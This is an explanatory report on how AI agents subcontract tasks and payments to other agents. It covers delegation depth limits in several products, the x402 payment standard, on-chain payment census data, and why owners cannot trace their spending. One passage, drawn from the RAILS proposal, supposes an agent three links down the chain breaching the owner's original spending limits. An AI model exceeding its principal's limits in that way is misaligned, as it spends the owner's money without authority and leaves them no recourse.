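# Lengthening delegation chains: AI agents that subcontract to other agents

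## What is a chain of AI agents, and who is in it?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as a web search. The software around the model performs the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent with a wallet can also make payments within this loop. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, treats an agent's purchase as a series of tool calls that turn the model's output into a transfer of money.

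The *owner* (in legal terms, the principal) is the person or organisation that the agent works for and whose money it spends. The owner's agent often passes part of the task, with some authority to act or spend, to another agent or service. Each such step is a *handoff*, and a *delegation chain* is the sequence of parties from the owner down to whoever finally does the work. An agent that gets its task from another agent is a *sub-agent*. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and so affects who answers for the outcome.

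### A market report for $50

Suppose an owner wants a market report and gives an assistant agent a budget of $100. The assistant spends $10 on model use (the fees an AI company charges to run the language model) and pays another company's research agent $40. The research agent lacks some of the figures it needs, so it buys them from a data broker's agent for $25. The broker doesn't have the figures either, so its agent buys them from a dataset service for $15.

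| Party | Receives | Pays onward | Keeps | Depth of the payment it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $10 | $0 | $10 | 1 |
| Research agent | $40 | $25 | $15 | 1 |
| Data broker's agent | $25 | $15 | $10 | 2 |
| Dataset service | $15 | $0 | $15 | 3 |

The owner's outlay is $50, and the other half of the budget stays unspent. The four payments add up to $90, though, because some of the same dollars move two or three times. Anyone who sized this little economy by adding up its transactions would overstate what the owner spent by 80%. (The $15 that rests with the research agent really belongs to the company behind it, which has its own model bill and servers to pay for. The example stops counting there.)

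*Depth* is the number of agents that authority has passed through, including the agent that pays. The assistant's own payments have depth 1, and the broker's payment to the dataset service has depth 3. Researchers count in slightly different ways, which matters when comparing their figures. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security in multi-agent systems, numbers the parties in order, starting with the human at zero, so an agent's number equals its depth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) limits further delegation to K hops, so K = 0 forbids an agent to delegate and a limit of K allows a maximum depth of K + 1. The market report requires K = 2 if buying from the dataset service counts as a purchase and not as a further delegation.

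### Spawning, paid tools and subcontracting

*Spawning* is when an agent starts sub-agents inside the software it already runs in, under the same account and bill. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the main agent writes a message summarising the task. The sub-agent, which normally sees nothing of the earlier conversation, does the work and returns only a summary. Its model use counts toward the same limits as the main conversation. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each sub-agent among the user's files and deletes it after 30 days by default. Sub-agents may spawn their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, or a depth of 4 counting the main conversation. Under the default settings, up to twenty can run at once, with no cap on the total over a session.

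When an agent spawns sub-agents, the owner gets one bill and, for at least a month, can read what each sub-agent did. If the assistant in the example splits its reading among five copies of itself, the $10 covers all five. If one of those copies hires the research agent, every payment from that point down is one step deeper in the chain, but the same companies receive the same money, so depth alone is a poor guide to how many outsiders are involved.

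A *paid tool* is a service that answers a request for a fee, such as a search index or a database. Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that each tool under MCP has a described input and output, and that the application making the call controls the connection and the security boundary around it. If an outside company owns the tool, that company runs it and bills for it. The buyer can log its requests and the responses, but can't see how the tool works inside. This hardly matters for a simple lookup, which involves few decisions.

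In *subcontracting*, by contrast, an agent passes work, for payment, to another company's agent, which has a great deal to decide. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for such exchanges, in April 2025, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported its move to the foundation that also hosts MCP. The hired company publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what its agent can do and how to reach it. The client sends a task, which gets an identifier, and can then follow it through states such as submitted, working, completed, or paused while the hired agent waits for more input.

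That is roughly all the client can follow. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol is designed to treat the remote agent as opaque. The client gets the agent's card and the task's identifier and states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Jones and Blount write that the remote agent "owns its execution". In the market report example, the research agent's company runs the agent, bills the $40 and holds the only full account of how the work went. The assistant sees the finished research and a price. A2A leaves the purchase itself to other standards, one of which can attach a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy.

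Opacity protects trade secrets, and some firms in the chain depend on it to stay in business. If a broker named its supplier, the research agent could buy from that supplier directly and save $10.

A buyer can't always tell which kind of link it is dealing with. Jones and Blount point out that the boundary depends on the interaction, not the code behind it, and that an agent with a simple skill could offer that skill as a tool. The dataset service might use its own agent to buy the figures from somebody else, and the broker would see the same price and data either way. The terminology can also be confusing, because Anthropic uses "subagent" for the spawned kind, while under the definition above the research agent and the broker's agent are sub-agents too.

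### Why agents hand work on

The most common technical reason for using a sub-agent is memory. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often less than a word). The developer Willison writes in *Subagents* that the limit is usually around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. A sub-agent starts with a fresh window, so it can read dozens of files and return a single page, and the files never take up space in the main agent's window.

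Sub-agents can also work at the same time. In 2025 Anthropic compared a single agent with a system in which a lead agent directed several sub-agents, and the multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher on the company's internal research test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one item after another and failed. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent, and early versions sometimes spawned 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Delegation can therefore multiply an owner's bill even when no outside company is in the chain.

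Delegation also allows specialisation, since a sub-agent can have its own instructions, a narrower set of tools, or a cheaper model for easy work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends using a sub-agent to review code, because it doesn't share the assumptions made in writing that code. The same guide advises against delegating small jobs or work in which each step needs the full output of the last.

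None of this requires another company, but getting data often does, because copies of the assistant don't have sales figures that only a dataset service holds. Sellers have started to cater to agents as customers. The documentation for Base, a blockchain network, shows developers how to set up an agent that sells market data to other agents for one cent a request.

Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an agent with a task. It can do the work itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, give it to an outside agent it has reason to trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. The researchers borrow from transaction cost economics, which explains why firms exist by comparing the cost of doing work in-house with the cost of finding, negotiating with and monitoring an outside supplier. Software already makes outside suppliers cheap to pay. If it also makes them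 cheap to find, more links in the chain should cross company lines.

### One payment, step by step

Cards are poorly suited to very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent request would be about thirty times its price. x402 is an open standard that puts the payment inside the web request instead. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-dormant status code in the web's basic protocol. Buyers mostly pay in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days of mid-2026, averaging about five cents. The broker's $15 purchase would be unusually large, but the mechanism is the same.

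x402's *Facilitator* divides the exchange into twelve steps and Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, into nine. Slightly compressed, it runs as follows:

1. The broker's agent sends the dataset service an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The service's server replies "402 Payment Required" and attaches its terms: the price, the address to pay, and the currencies and networks it accepts.
3. The agent picks one of the options and signs an authorisation to move $15 from its wallet to that address. (A wallet is in effect a secret key that controls a balance. The signature proves that the holder of the key agreed to this transfer.)
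4. The agent sends its request again, with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a *facilitator*, a service that checks it against the terms. If the check succeeds, the server prepares the data.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator relays the authorisation to a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger, and waits for confirmation.
7. The server delivers the data together with a receipt.

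The facilitator never holds the money, and a seller can do without one by checking and settling payments itself. According to Cloudflare, a buyer needs only a wallet, with no account or login at the seller. An agent can therefore buy from a company it has just found, but the seller may learn nothing about its customer beyond a wallet address.

A seller can charge a fixed price, charge for actual use up to a maximum the buyer has authorised, or collect many small payments in a batch. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) notes that nobody can reverse a fixed-price payment once it has gone through, so the seller has to send any refund as a separate payment.

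The ledger's public record is permanent but contains little detail. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of x402 traffic, distinguishes three parties: the facilitator, which appears on the ledger as the sender of the transaction; the payer, whose wallet signed it; and the operator, the business that may control many wallets. The owner may be none of these. For the $15 purchase, the ledger would show that one wallet paid another at a certain time. Hodge (2026) observes in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a simple scheduled script would leave an identical trace. No human approves the payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast.

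### What the owner cannot yet tell

The owner of the market report knows of two payments, $10 to a model provider and $40 to a research agent. The broker's $15 payment is on a public ledger, but nothing in the x402 exchange links it to the $25 the broker received, or links either sum to the owner's $40. *Attribution* means linking a payment to the agents that caused it and to the owner it was made for. Can anyone do that here, and who in the chain would have to disclose their payment records?

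The owner's instruction passes through the same agents as the payment. Suppose the owner wanted only data that it may lawfully republish. The assistant has to pass that condition to the research agent, the research agent has to pass it to the broker's agent, and the broker's agent has to apply it when choosing a dataset. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can fail. An agent summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent only part of the description, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. Even if every login is valid, part of the owner's request may be lost by the third handoff, and the dataset service may be unable to check what the owner asked for.

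*Accountability* means that an identifiable person or company must explain an action and answer for its results. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing payments between agents, describes a similar case in which an agent hands sourcing to a broker agent, which hands a booking to a carrier agent. A breach of the original limits happens three links down, with no merchant of record and no way to dispute the charge. If the figures in the market report are stolen or false, the owner gets the $15 back only if the dataset service returns it. Does the dataset service, the broker, the company behind the research agent, or the supplier of the assistant owe the owner an explanation and the rest of the money? And if the owner publishes the report and a third party suffers a loss, does the owner answer for a purchase from a company it had never heard of?

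## How long are the chains today, and are they growing?

Spawning and subcontracting leave different evidence. The company that makes an agent decides how deeply sub-agents may nest and usually publishes the limit, but the limit doesn't show how deeply people nest them in practice. Nobody sets a limit on subcontracting. Some subcontracting payments are on public ledgers, where researchers can count them, but a ledger doesn't record which payment led to another.

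### How deeply products let sub-agents nest

Most products count only the layers below the main agent, so one layer of sub-agents means a depth of 2.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allows one layer of sub-agents by default. As of June 2026, OpenAI advises users in the Codex documentation to keep that limit unless they specifically need recursive delegation. With a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate can trigger repeated rounds of spawning, which uses more tokens and time. Codex also spawns sub-agents only when the user asks. A user who wants six aspects of a code change checked separately can have six sub-agents, all at depth 2.

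Anthropic changed the limit on nesting depth in Claude Code three times in the summer of 2026. Until June, a sub-agent couldn't start another one. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) then announced chains of up to five layers, capped to prevent runaway trees of agents. The product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists the later changes. On 17 July, the company limited each session to 200 sub-agents "to stop runaway delegation loops". On 21 July, it switched nesting off by default and allowed only 20 sub-agents to run at once. Three days later, it switched nesting back on with the current default of three layers, and on 7 August it dropped the limit of 200 because it had been blocking new agents in long sessions. The changelog gives no reason for cutting the depth, but the caps from the same week suggest that Anthropic was worried about runaway spawning.

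According to an entry from 7 July, Anthropic had made sub-agents less likely to hand their *entire* task to another sub-agent. Such a handoff adds a level to the chain without dividing the work or bringing in any new skill, so some of the depth in these systems may have been waste.

The default is also easy to change. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a user can set the number of layers with a single variable, and Claude Code withholds the spawning tool from sub-agents in the bottom layer, so they have to do the work themselves.

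OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, allows at most five layers of sub-agents, which is also the default. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, results travel back up one level at a time, and each agent sees only what its direct children report. Up to five agents can therefore condense a finding from the bottom layer before the user reads it. Each agent may have five active children. If every agent used its full allowance, the tree would hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents. An owner therefore can't infer much from a depth limit about how many agents they are paying for unless another limit caps the total, as Claude Code's session-wide cap of 20 does.

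OpenAI also runs sub-agents on its own servers for developers who build on its models. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* that this mode arrived with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of sub-agents. By default three can be active at a time, and that setting has no upper bound either. Each agent's name contains its line of descent, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is an agent at depth 3. The developer can tell the model to spawn sub-agents only when a user asks, or to delegate on its own initiative whenever parallel work would help.

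| Product | Period | Layers of sub-agents by default | Greatest depth by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | until early June 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Code | from the week of 8 June 2026 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Code | from 21 July 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Code | from 24 July 2026 | 3 | 4 |
| Codex | as of June 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenClaw | current documentation | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI's hosted mode | from July 2026 | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

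Permitted depth has grown over 2026, though with a sharp reversal in July. The number of agents can also grow without more depth. In May Anthropic introduced "dynamic workflows", in which Claude Code coordinates tens to hundreds of agents in the background, and in July it set a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents.

### How people use sub-agents

There is much less data on actual use. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code usage data and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions running at once. Only 4.7% reached four or more. But people start these sessions themselves, so each main agent has depth 1 however many others run beside it. The data couldn't show whether a session had spawned sub-agents, so even a single session might have contained a deep tree of them.

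The study offers a reason to expect deeper chains. Even users who ran several sessions spent over 80% of their active time with only one running. The researchers suspect that human attention is the limit, since a person can steer only one or two agents at a time. If they are right, someone who wants to use twenty agents needs another agent to manage them, which adds a layer to the chain.

Measuring the depth of chains directly should be possible. Since May 2026, Claude Code's telemetry has labeled a sub-agent's activity with the identifiers of the sub-agent and the agent that started it. A company that collects this telemetry could reconstruct the tree of agents for every session and publish the depths.

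GitHub, by contrast, has cut back on delegation in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. Its engineers used language models to review complete sessions and find where delegation helped and where it got in the way. They found that Copilot often started a sub-agent for a job that was already narrow and fully described, and the sub-agent then searched the code again while the main agent waited. GitHub changed the instructions so that the main agent does focused work itself and delegates when a task is broad or splits into independent parts.

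GitHub tested the new version against the old one on real users. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, and waiting time for the slowest 5% of sessions fell by 5%, with no loss of quality. Sub-agents' models ran for 12% less time per user on average. GitHub doesn't give the number of handoffs or the depth of the chains before and after, so the 12% drop could come from fewer sub-agents or from shorter jobs. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that chains simply keep lengthening as agents improve. A company that pays for the computing, or whose customers wait for the answer, has good reason to remove handoffs that don't help.

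### What a census of x402 payments found

The largest body of public evidence on subcontracting is the record of x402 payments, which agents make by signing a transfer as part of a web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* identified 136.7 million of these payments on the Base network from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average.

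Of these payments, 84.98% stayed within a single wallet or a cluster of linked wallets, so they weren't purchases from an independent seller. The researchers linked wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a distinctive pattern in their addresses. In 21.20% of all payments, a wallet provably paid itself or paid within a closed group that no money left. Another 63.78% moved between wallets in the same linked cluster. The remaining 15.02%, about 20.5 million payments worth $12.8 million, reached an address outside any cluster that the researchers could identify.

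One of the largest clusters belongs to an operator called lnpay. A single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's central address and none to an outside seller, and 98.34% of the money received there went back to the funder. The wallets also passed about $1.26 million among themselves. Following this money from address to address would reveal long paths, but the paper describes it as the operator's own capital circulating, so a long payment path isn't necessarily a long delegation chain.

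Growth in the raw count is just as hard to interpret. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other on the 28th. The facilitators that relay x402 payments cover the network fees, so an operator can produce millions of payments at almost no cost. The researchers estimated the fees for the entire count at about $355,583. They also found that the number of payers was shrinking while each made more payments. The same caution applies to the 11.64 million monthly payments that Jin and colleagues counted on Base.

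It is hard to tell how much of the $12.8 million was spent on genuine purchases. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably went from an unlinked payer to a seller in the main public catalogue of x402 services. More may have gone to real businesses that don't advertise there. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base lead to just 811 payment addresses, only 249 of which ever earned as much as $10. About half of the websites still responded with a request for payment when the researchers tried them. A research agent that needed data from a subcontractor in June 2026 would have had few established sellers to choose from.

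### What the payment graph can and cannot show about length

The researchers also drew the payments as a graph, with a point for each address and an arrow from each payer to each recipient. The graph is a collection of separate stars, each with a hub surrounded by wallets that pay almost nobody else. The twenty largest stars account for 93% of payments. The researchers contrast this with a marketplace in which value passes through intermediaries, and they support the contrast with six measures of the graph's shape.

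One of them is the *strongly connected core*, a set of addresses in which money can flow along the arrows from any member to any other. On Base this core is nearly empty. A route from A to B to C belongs to the core only if money also flows back from C to A, so the paper is wrong to state that the core would hold any such route. In the market report, the dataset service never pays the owner's assistant, so the route forms no cycle. An economy made up of a million such chains would have no strongly connected core.

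Two other measures have the same limitation. *Reciprocity* measures how often a payment in one direction is matched by a payment back, which never happens in a one-way chain. *Bipartivity* measures how cleanly the addresses divide into two groups, with every payment crossing between them. A chain divides perfectly, with the assistant and the broker in one group and the research agent and the dataset service in the other.

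| Measure | Observed on Base | Expected from one-way chains |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly connected core | nearly empty | empty |
| Reciprocity | 0.025 | about zero |
| Bipartivity | 96% of the maximum | the maximum |
| Payments to addresses that never pay onward | 20.40% | 50% in the market report example |

The bottom row, the share of payments that end at an address that never pays onward, comes closest to measuring length. The share would be 100% if every purchase had a depth of 1 and no seller ever bought anything. In the market report it is two of the four payments, those to the model provider and the dataset service, and in unbranched chains of depth 3 it would be one third. The paper's figure of 20.40% means that most payments went to addresses that also paid somebody, although the paper interprets it as a sign that money goes from payer to hub and stops. Wallets paying themselves explain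 part of the low figure, and circulation inside clusters probably explains most of the rest. The figure is therefore consistent with long chains but doesn't demonstrate them.

The census totals also allow a rough count of possible middlemen. The researchers found 491,587 addresses that paid and 116,781 that received, but their graph has only 536,690 addresses, so about 71,700 must have done both. That is 61% of all recipients. This group includes every middleman that uses a single address, but also the self-payers and the wallets inside clusters. The number of real subcontractors among them is unknown.

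The count could miss a middleman that has more than one address. Suppose the broker receives the research agent's $25 in one wallet, moves the money to a company account, and pays the dataset service from another wallet. Transfers between the broker's own accounts aren't x402 payments, so a graph of x402 payments would show two unrelated purchases instead of a chain.

The star-shaped payment patterns are stronger evidence than any of these measures. When thousands of wallets pay only one hub, and the hub sends the money back to the funder, the payments do not form a subcontracting chain. Much of the traffic by volume fits this pattern. Real subcontracting, if it exists, would be in the small remainder and would barely affect a statistic dominated by a few huge operators.

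None of the six measures gives the length of a chain. A researcher could estimate it by taking each payment into an address, looking for a smaller payment out of it soon afterwards, and repeating the search at the next address. Busy brokers would produce many false matches, since a broker that makes a purchase every few seconds will always have bought something just after a customer paid. The researcher would need the broker's records to tell real links from coincidences.

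### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, examined who was paying in $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three networks since May 2025. He removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. The remaining $25.62 million looked like commerce.

He then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires that the payer did this for months and either appears in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. Of the $25.62 million, roughly $1.9 million (7.5%) passed the permissive test and $154,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one.

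Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one thing from one seller, because he treats a fixed price as the mark of a simple script. A broker's agent that always buys the same dataset at the same price would count as a script, though one would expect to find such buyers in the middle of a chain. The agents in the market report would all fail even the permissive test, since their payments average far more than a dollar. The estimate is best suited to agents that shop around for small items, and it could be quite inaccurate for subcontractors.

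His figures show little sign of growth. The number of agents rose in the spring of 2026, peaked around the middle of the year and then fell back, and the agents spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in total. But purchases of AI services picked up again in mid-2026, this time through a payment router instead of a single storefront. This change points towards longer chains, because a router stands between the buyer and the seller and so probably adds one more party to each purchase.

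### Payments that public ledgers miss

Some x402 sellers collect payment for many purchases at once. If the broker serves ten customers in a day and settles with the dataset service in the evening, the ledger shows ten incoming payments of $25 and one outgoing payment of $150. It doesn't link any particular customer's $25 to a tenth of the evening payment.

Custodial platforms, which hold money for their customers, create a different gap. Such a platform can record a payment between two customers' agents in its own books, so the payment never appears on the public ledger. It can also fund thousands of wallets from one treasury, which looks very much like an operator funding thousands of wallets to pay itself. The census researchers concede this, so they don't call the 63.78% of payments inside linked groups fake. Some of those payments could be real purchases between strangers who use the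 same platform, and some could be links in a delegation chain.

Payments by card, bank transfer, subscription or monthly invoice leave no trace on a blockchain. The owner in the market report might well pay the $10 for model use by card, and the research agent's company could have an annual contract with the broker. A chain can also start with a card payment and continue with blockchain payments, so each record holds only part of it.

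We can't yet learn much about chain length from card payments by agents. Mastercard's pilot in October 2026 consisted of nine payments to two providers, far too few to estimate a typical length. A bigger programme wouldn't be enough by itself. If the assistant paid the research company by card, and the research company paid the broker with its own card, the card network would record two valid transactions from different customers and have no reason to connect them.

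## How does an owner lose sight of where the money went?

Every dollar the owner paid for the market report left a record somewhere. The research agent's company has a record of the $25 it paid the broker, and the broker has a record of the $15 it paid the dataset service, but the owner has neither record.

### What the owner has on file

| Payment | What the owner has | Who has the rest |
|---|---|---|
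| $10, assistant to model provider | the provider's bill, and transcripts of any sub-agents if the software saves them | the model provider |
| $40, assistant to research agent | the price, the task's identifier, a receipt and the finished research | the research agent's company |
| $25, research agent to broker | nothing | the research agent's company and the broker |
| $15, broker to dataset service | nothing, except a public ledger entry the owner couldn't recognise | the broker and the dataset service |

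The *traceable share* is the fraction of an owner's spending that someone can follow to its final recipients. Using only their records, the owner can trace just the $10 of the $50 that went to the model provider, so the share is 20%. The owner knows that the research company received $40 but not how much of it the company kept.

If the research company disclosed its purchase from the broker, the owner could also trace the $15 the company kept, and the share would rise to 50%. If the broker then did the same, the share would reach 100%. The broker's disclosure wouldn't help an owner who had never heard of the broker, so one refusal near the top of the chain hides everything below it.

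An owner can lose track of money when several agents share a key or wallet, when a supplier charges a single price that includes its own purchases, when many payments settle together, or when a payment goes to an address with no name attached. These problems need different remedies, and the owner can fix only some of them alone.

### Several agents, one key

Model providers and many paid tools bill by API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. If the assistant and five sub-agents all use the same key, the bill may show only their total. If one sub-agent got stuck in a loop and spent $7 of the $10, the total would look the same as if all six had worked properly. Wallets have the same problem, because a signature doesn't show which of the programs sharing the wallet's key made it.

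This break can arise entirely inside one company, which can repair it without anyone else's permission by giving each agent its own key or labelling each call. Mattson (2026), in *For Agentic AI, the Delegation Chain Is the Cost Chain*, illustrates the result with a $40 charge to one person, made up of $12 for the main agent, $7 and $8 for two sub-agents, and $3, $4 and $6 for three tools. Mattson writes for SecureAuth, which sells software that checks each call before it goes ahead. The same check records who started the work, which team they belong to, how the agent got its authority and what the call cost. With cloud computing, by contrast, somebody had to remember to label each resource so that accountants could trace the spending later.

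The method is convincing for spending within the company. But the $6 for a tool is only a price, and if the tool's owner spent $4 of it on another service, Mattson's tree would not show that payment.

Sharing can also obscure who received the money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a blockchain registry where agents can declare an identity and a payment wallet. Several agents may declare the same wallet, and a payment into it doesn't show which of them earned the money. An agent's wallet can also change. The researchers therefore credited a payment to an agent only if no other agent had declared that wallet at the time, and discarded the rest.

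### One price for everything below it

The research company's $40 covers its model use, its servers, its profit and the $25 it paid the broker, but the assistant can't split the figure into those parts. This matters only between companies. When one department charges another a single price, the firm's accountants can check both departments' books.

Bundling may become more common. Nick Elprin, a co-founder of the software company Domino Data Lab, predicts in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that businesses will pay for outcomes and stop talking about tokens. A supplier's model fees would then be hidden in its price, as the broker's $25 already is. According to Ramp, an expense management company, 14% of traditional subscription software vendors now have a separate AI line on their bills, up from 8% a year earlier. The other 86% may not charge for AI or may include it in the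 general price, and a customer can't tell which from the bill.

An owner who gets a separate bill from each vendor may still not know what caused the charges. Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti gave IT Brew the example of a user who asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for last night's sales. Copilot fetches the figures from Salesforce, notices a problem and opens a support ticket in ServiceNow. All three products charge by use. The user's company can see what it owes each vendor, but it can't see that a single question caused all three charges unless someone matches the three usage logs.

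### Many payments, one settlement

Recording each small payment on a blockchain costs money. *How batched settlement works*, by USDC issuer Circle, puts the smallest practical payment at about one cent if each payment settles separately, and at a ten-thousandth of a cent if thousands settle together.

x402 got its own version in May 2026. As d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, explain, the buyer first sets money aside and then attaches a signed voucher to each request. The voucher is for the running total. If data costs one cent a request, the first voucher is for one cent, the second for two cents and the thousandth for $10. The seller can check a voucher without consulting the blockchain and needs only the latest one to collect everything it is owed. Under x402's *Batch Settlement*, the seller periodically claims the latest vouchers from many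 buyers in one transaction, then moves the money to its own address in another.

Suppose the broker's agent bought the figures for the market report in 1,500 one-cent requests, with thousands of requests for other customers in between. The last voucher proves the total the broker owes but doesn't show which customer each cent was for. The broker's software doesn't record this by default either, because it keeps the state of its account with the seller only in memory. After a restart, it can recover that state from the seller and the blockchain and continue paying, but the state doesn't include a list of purchases. To assign costs to customers, the broker has to record a task identifier with each request.

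Circle goes a step further and nets payments against each other. Its service calculates each participant's overall balance change and applies all the changes in one transaction. Suppose a batch contained only the $40, $25 and $15 payments from the market report. The assistant's balance would fall by $40, while the research company's would rise by $15, the broker's by $10 and the dataset service's by $15. The $25 and $15 payments would not appear on the ledger. Anyone could still see where the $40 ended up, but the owner could not tell from the balance changes who had hired whom.

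A batch that small would defeat the purpose. When a batch holds thousands of payments, each company's change in balance combines the business of many owners, and the $40 is no longer recognisable. Circle's system checks the signature on each payment, so Circle has the details of each one for a time, even though they never reach the public ledger.

Batching also happens inside companies. A monthly bill from a model provider is a batch, and a company that logged every call can divide it by task. But the owner has no such log for a batch between the broker and the dataset service.

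### An address instead of a name

A company knows which wallets are its own but may know much less about the wallets it pays. Hodge writes that x402 wasn't designed to establish who is responsible for a payment. Public registries let people declare that an agent's address is theirs, but the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants don't make one. He also worries that agents' payments are too small to trigger most value checks and too numerous for frequency checks that assume a human buyer.

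In the census in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, the researchers could match a catalogued seller to only about 1.5% of the money that went outside the linked wallets. For the rest, they had addresses but no names.

A purchase through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for hiring agents, combines nearly all of these problems. The marketplace holds the client's money in escrow until the work is done. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found 669 reviews of agents on Base that cited a specific x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the same address, the marketplace's shared escrow. The deposit carries no job number. The escrow later pays the hired agent at an address that needn't match the wallet the agent declared in the registry. In the study's data, the two sets of addresses did not overlap.

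The client can follow its payment one step further than outsiders such as the researchers can, but only to an address. It knows which job it paid for, and the escrow publishes the job number and the recipient's address when it releases the money.

Verified identities would help. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that agents need stable identities tied to accountable legal entities and human owners, and points to Natural, a payments company that ties agents' identities to verifiable legal ones. But each verification covers only one link in the chain. If the research company checks that the broker is a registered business, the owner learns nothing unless the research company passes on the broker's name.

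### Markup on markup

Every intermediary between the owner and the final supplier takes a cut, and the cuts compound. If each of *n* intermediaries keeps a fraction *m* of what it receives, the final supplier gets (1 − *m*)ⁿ of the original payment. With a cut of 20%, that is 80% after one intermediary, 64% after two and 51% after three. After five it is 33%. Looked at from the other end, an owner with three intermediaries pays $1.95 for every dollar that reaches the final supplier. (A cut of 20% of receipts is the same as a markup of 25% on costs, so an intermediary can quote whichever figure sounds better.)

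For the market report, the assistant paid the research agent $40. The research company kept $15 (37.5%) and paid the broker $25. The broker kept $10 (40%) and paid the dataset service the remaining $15, or 37.5% of the original $40.

None of this proves that money was wasted. The owner wanted a report, and the research agent turned raw figures into one. An intermediary earns its margin when it does something the owner would otherwise have to do or pay for, such as finding a supplier, checking the data, combining several sources or taking the loss when a supplier fails. The escrow marketplace is a real example. It deducts a platform fee and an evaluator's fee before paying the hired agent, but in return an evaluator can check the work, and the client gets a refund if the job fails or expires. An ordinary fixed-price x402 payment offers no such protection.

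An intermediary that forwards a request and passes the answer back unchanged is harder to judge. The first one may deserve a fee for knowing where to look. A second reseller that buys from the first probably adds another 25% to the price without adding anything useful. The owner can't tell the useful broker from the useless one from the price alone, but can compare offers. If another research agent produces an equally good report for $30, the one the owner hired is too expensive, whatever its costs are.

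For the same reason, when the price is fixed, the supplier's costs are usually not the owner's concern. The owner agreed to $40, can judge the report and could have gone elsewhere. If the research agent finds the figures for $5 instead of $25, its company keeps the savings, and if they cost $45, the company loses money, so it has a reason to shop carefully. So far, x402 sellers have mostly used fixed prices. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found 259 listings that offered to charge for actual use up to a maximum, but the addresses behind them had earned at most $1,040.63 in total by June 2026.

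An owner who has agreed to cover a supplier's costs needs to see the supplier's receipts. Suppose the research company bills the owner for whatever it buys plus 25%. It earns $3.75 on a $15 dataset and $15 on a $60 one, so it does better buying the expensive dataset even if the cheaper one would do. Advertisers have had to commission audits to learn how much their automated intermediaries keep.

Even with a fixed price, the owner may need to know who the supplier is. The owner of the market report wanted data it could lawfully republish, and a fair price is no evidence that the dataset service had the right to sell the figures. Companies that won't disclose what they paid might still agree to name the supplier, although a broker afraid of losing its customer to the supplier will resist even that.

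### Overspending and unexplained spending

A company overspends when it pays more than it planned or more than the result was worth. Spending is unexplained when nobody can say which agent caused it or what it bought. News reports about AI bills tend not to distinguish between the two, but most of the evidence from companies is about overspending.

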